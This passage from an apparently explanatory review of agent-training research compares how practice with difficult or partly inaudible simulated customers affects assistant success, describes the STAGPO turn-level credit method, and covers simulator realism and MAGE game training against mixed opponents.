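This is fairly direct evidence that practice with difficult customers helps the assistant, and the practice did not make it worse with easy ones. About 60% of the improvement came from requests for unavailable services, where the assistant mainly has to learn to refuse and carry on with the rest of the task. The training and test customers came from the same simulator, so the experiment does not show whether the assistant could cope with kinds of difficulty absent from its training.

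### When practice with unclear customers fails

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tests a narrower kind of difficulty and reports a less encouraging result. Bao, Zhang and colleagues kept the simulated customer the same but replaced a random share of its sentences with the word "inaudible" before they reached the assistant. The customer did not know what the assistant had missed. Since nothing else changed, any difference in success must come from the lost sentences.

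They trained assistants by reinforcement learning with different shares of sentences missing, then tested each with both clear and unclear customers. The table shows the percentage of tasks a 4-billion-parameter model completed.

| Sentences missing in training | Shop tasks, all sentences heard | Shop tasks, 40% missing | Bookings, all sentences heard | Bookings, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
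| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| None | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Missing sentences lowered the success of the assistant trained with clear customers by 12.7 points on shop tasks and 10.9 on bookings. Training with unclear customers did not reliably recover the loss, and on shop tasks it also lowered success with clear customers by 7 to 9 points. Mixing clear and unclear customers, or gradually removing more sentences, did no better.

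Telling the assistant to ask more questions barely changed its success either, even though it asked five times as often after a missing sentence. The researchers also replayed 150 booking conversations from the point where an important detail seemed to have been lost. One request to repeat the lost sentence recovered 41% of the improvement the full sentence would have brought, though only 25% in the 105 cases that passed a closer check. Asking after every missing sentence recovered 12%, so the assistant needed to work out which details still mattered.

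Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches this poorly because it gives every turn of a conversation the same credit. If a booking succeeds, a useful question about the date gets as much credit as a pointless repeated search. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the assistant note before each action what the task requires, what is missing and how it is trying to find out. It then compares turns from different attempts that reached the same situation. The credit for turn $t$ of attempt $i$ is

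$$A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac{G_{i,t}-\bar G}{\sigma},$$

where $A_i$ is the usual credit for the whole attempt, $G_{i,t}$ is the final reward, reduced slightly for each turn still to come, and $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over all turns in that situation. Dividing by $\sigma$, the spread of rewards on the task, keeps the two terms on a similar scale. If two attempts both lack the date, and one asks for it and succeeds while the other guesses and fails, the question now gets more credit than the guess.

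When 40% of sentences were missing in both training and testing, the new method raised booking success from 74.8% to 81.5%. An assistant trained by the same method with only clear customers reached 80.8% in the same test, so nearly all of this model's gain came from better learning rather than practice with unclear customers. For a model half the size, the practice seems to have added more, raising success from 72.9% to 76.8%.

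The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shim and colleagues' customers created unfamiliar situations in which the assistant had a good response available, such as refusing an impossible request, and it learned from example conversations. Bao and colleagues' customers withheld information, and the assistant had to learn by trial and error how to recover it. Extra practice is more useful when training can show the learner what it should have done.

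### How real are simulated customers?

Neither study tested its assistants with real customers. Shim and colleagues based their four behaviours on marketing research and logs of real conversations with language models. Nine judges preferred the new simulator to a simpler one about 70% of the time. This shows that it was the more convincing of the two, but not how closely it resembles real customers or how often real people behave this way.

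Conversations with lost sentences resemble ordinary conversation even less. A person who forgets to mention a date leaves no "inaudible" marker to warn the assistant, and may also be vague, inconsistent or wrong. Bao and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

A less capable language model is not a reliable substitute for a less capable person either. In an early experiment, Bao and colleagues trained assistants with either a smaller or a larger model playing the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better with the customer it had practised with, but after eight passes the reverse was true.

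*MIMESIS* (2026) tries to make simulated customers more realistic by training them to show 13 behaviours, including keeping their standards to themselves, changing their demands partway through and refusing to clarify. The training rewards a customer for showing a behaviour naturally and at a suitable moment. The customer must also stay consistent with the facts of the case, so it can withhold only information it has. High scores on these criteria would still need to be checked against how real customers behave.

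### Random and patterned opponents for language models

In Ananda Kumar's card-game tests, language models served as weak outside opponents. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead made a language model the learner and trained it against a mixed pool. The model plays three games against the same opponent and writes itself notes after each one. Its reward for a game is its score minus its score in the previous game. These differences add up to its score in the last game, so losing early games can be worthwhile if the model learns something useful from them.

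In tic-tac-toe, the pool contained programs that search ahead, players that favour a fixed pattern and players that move at random. By the last game of a series, the trained model beat a moderately strong search program 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for an earlier method of learning across games. Against a much stronger search program that it had not played in training, it drew 81.2% of first games and every final game.

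Changing the training pool had mixed results. The original model played half of its training games against search programs and half against patterned or random players. When patterned players made up a larger share, the win rate against the moderate program fell to 57.8%. A model trained against only one fixed opponent did slightly better than the original against the moderate program, but took longer to reach the point where it drew every game against the stronger program.

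Variety therefore seems to have helped the model adapt to an unfamiliar strong opponent, but too many simple players did harm. The experiment cannot show what the random players contributed, because no version removed only them.

How the model learned mattered at least as much as which opponents were in the pool. Beating a random player is easy, while a draw with a strong program may be an excellent result, so the researchers compared each series of games with other series against the same opponent. When they mixed opponents in these comparisons, success against the moderate program fell from 67.2% to 54.7%, a larger drop than from adding too many patterned players.
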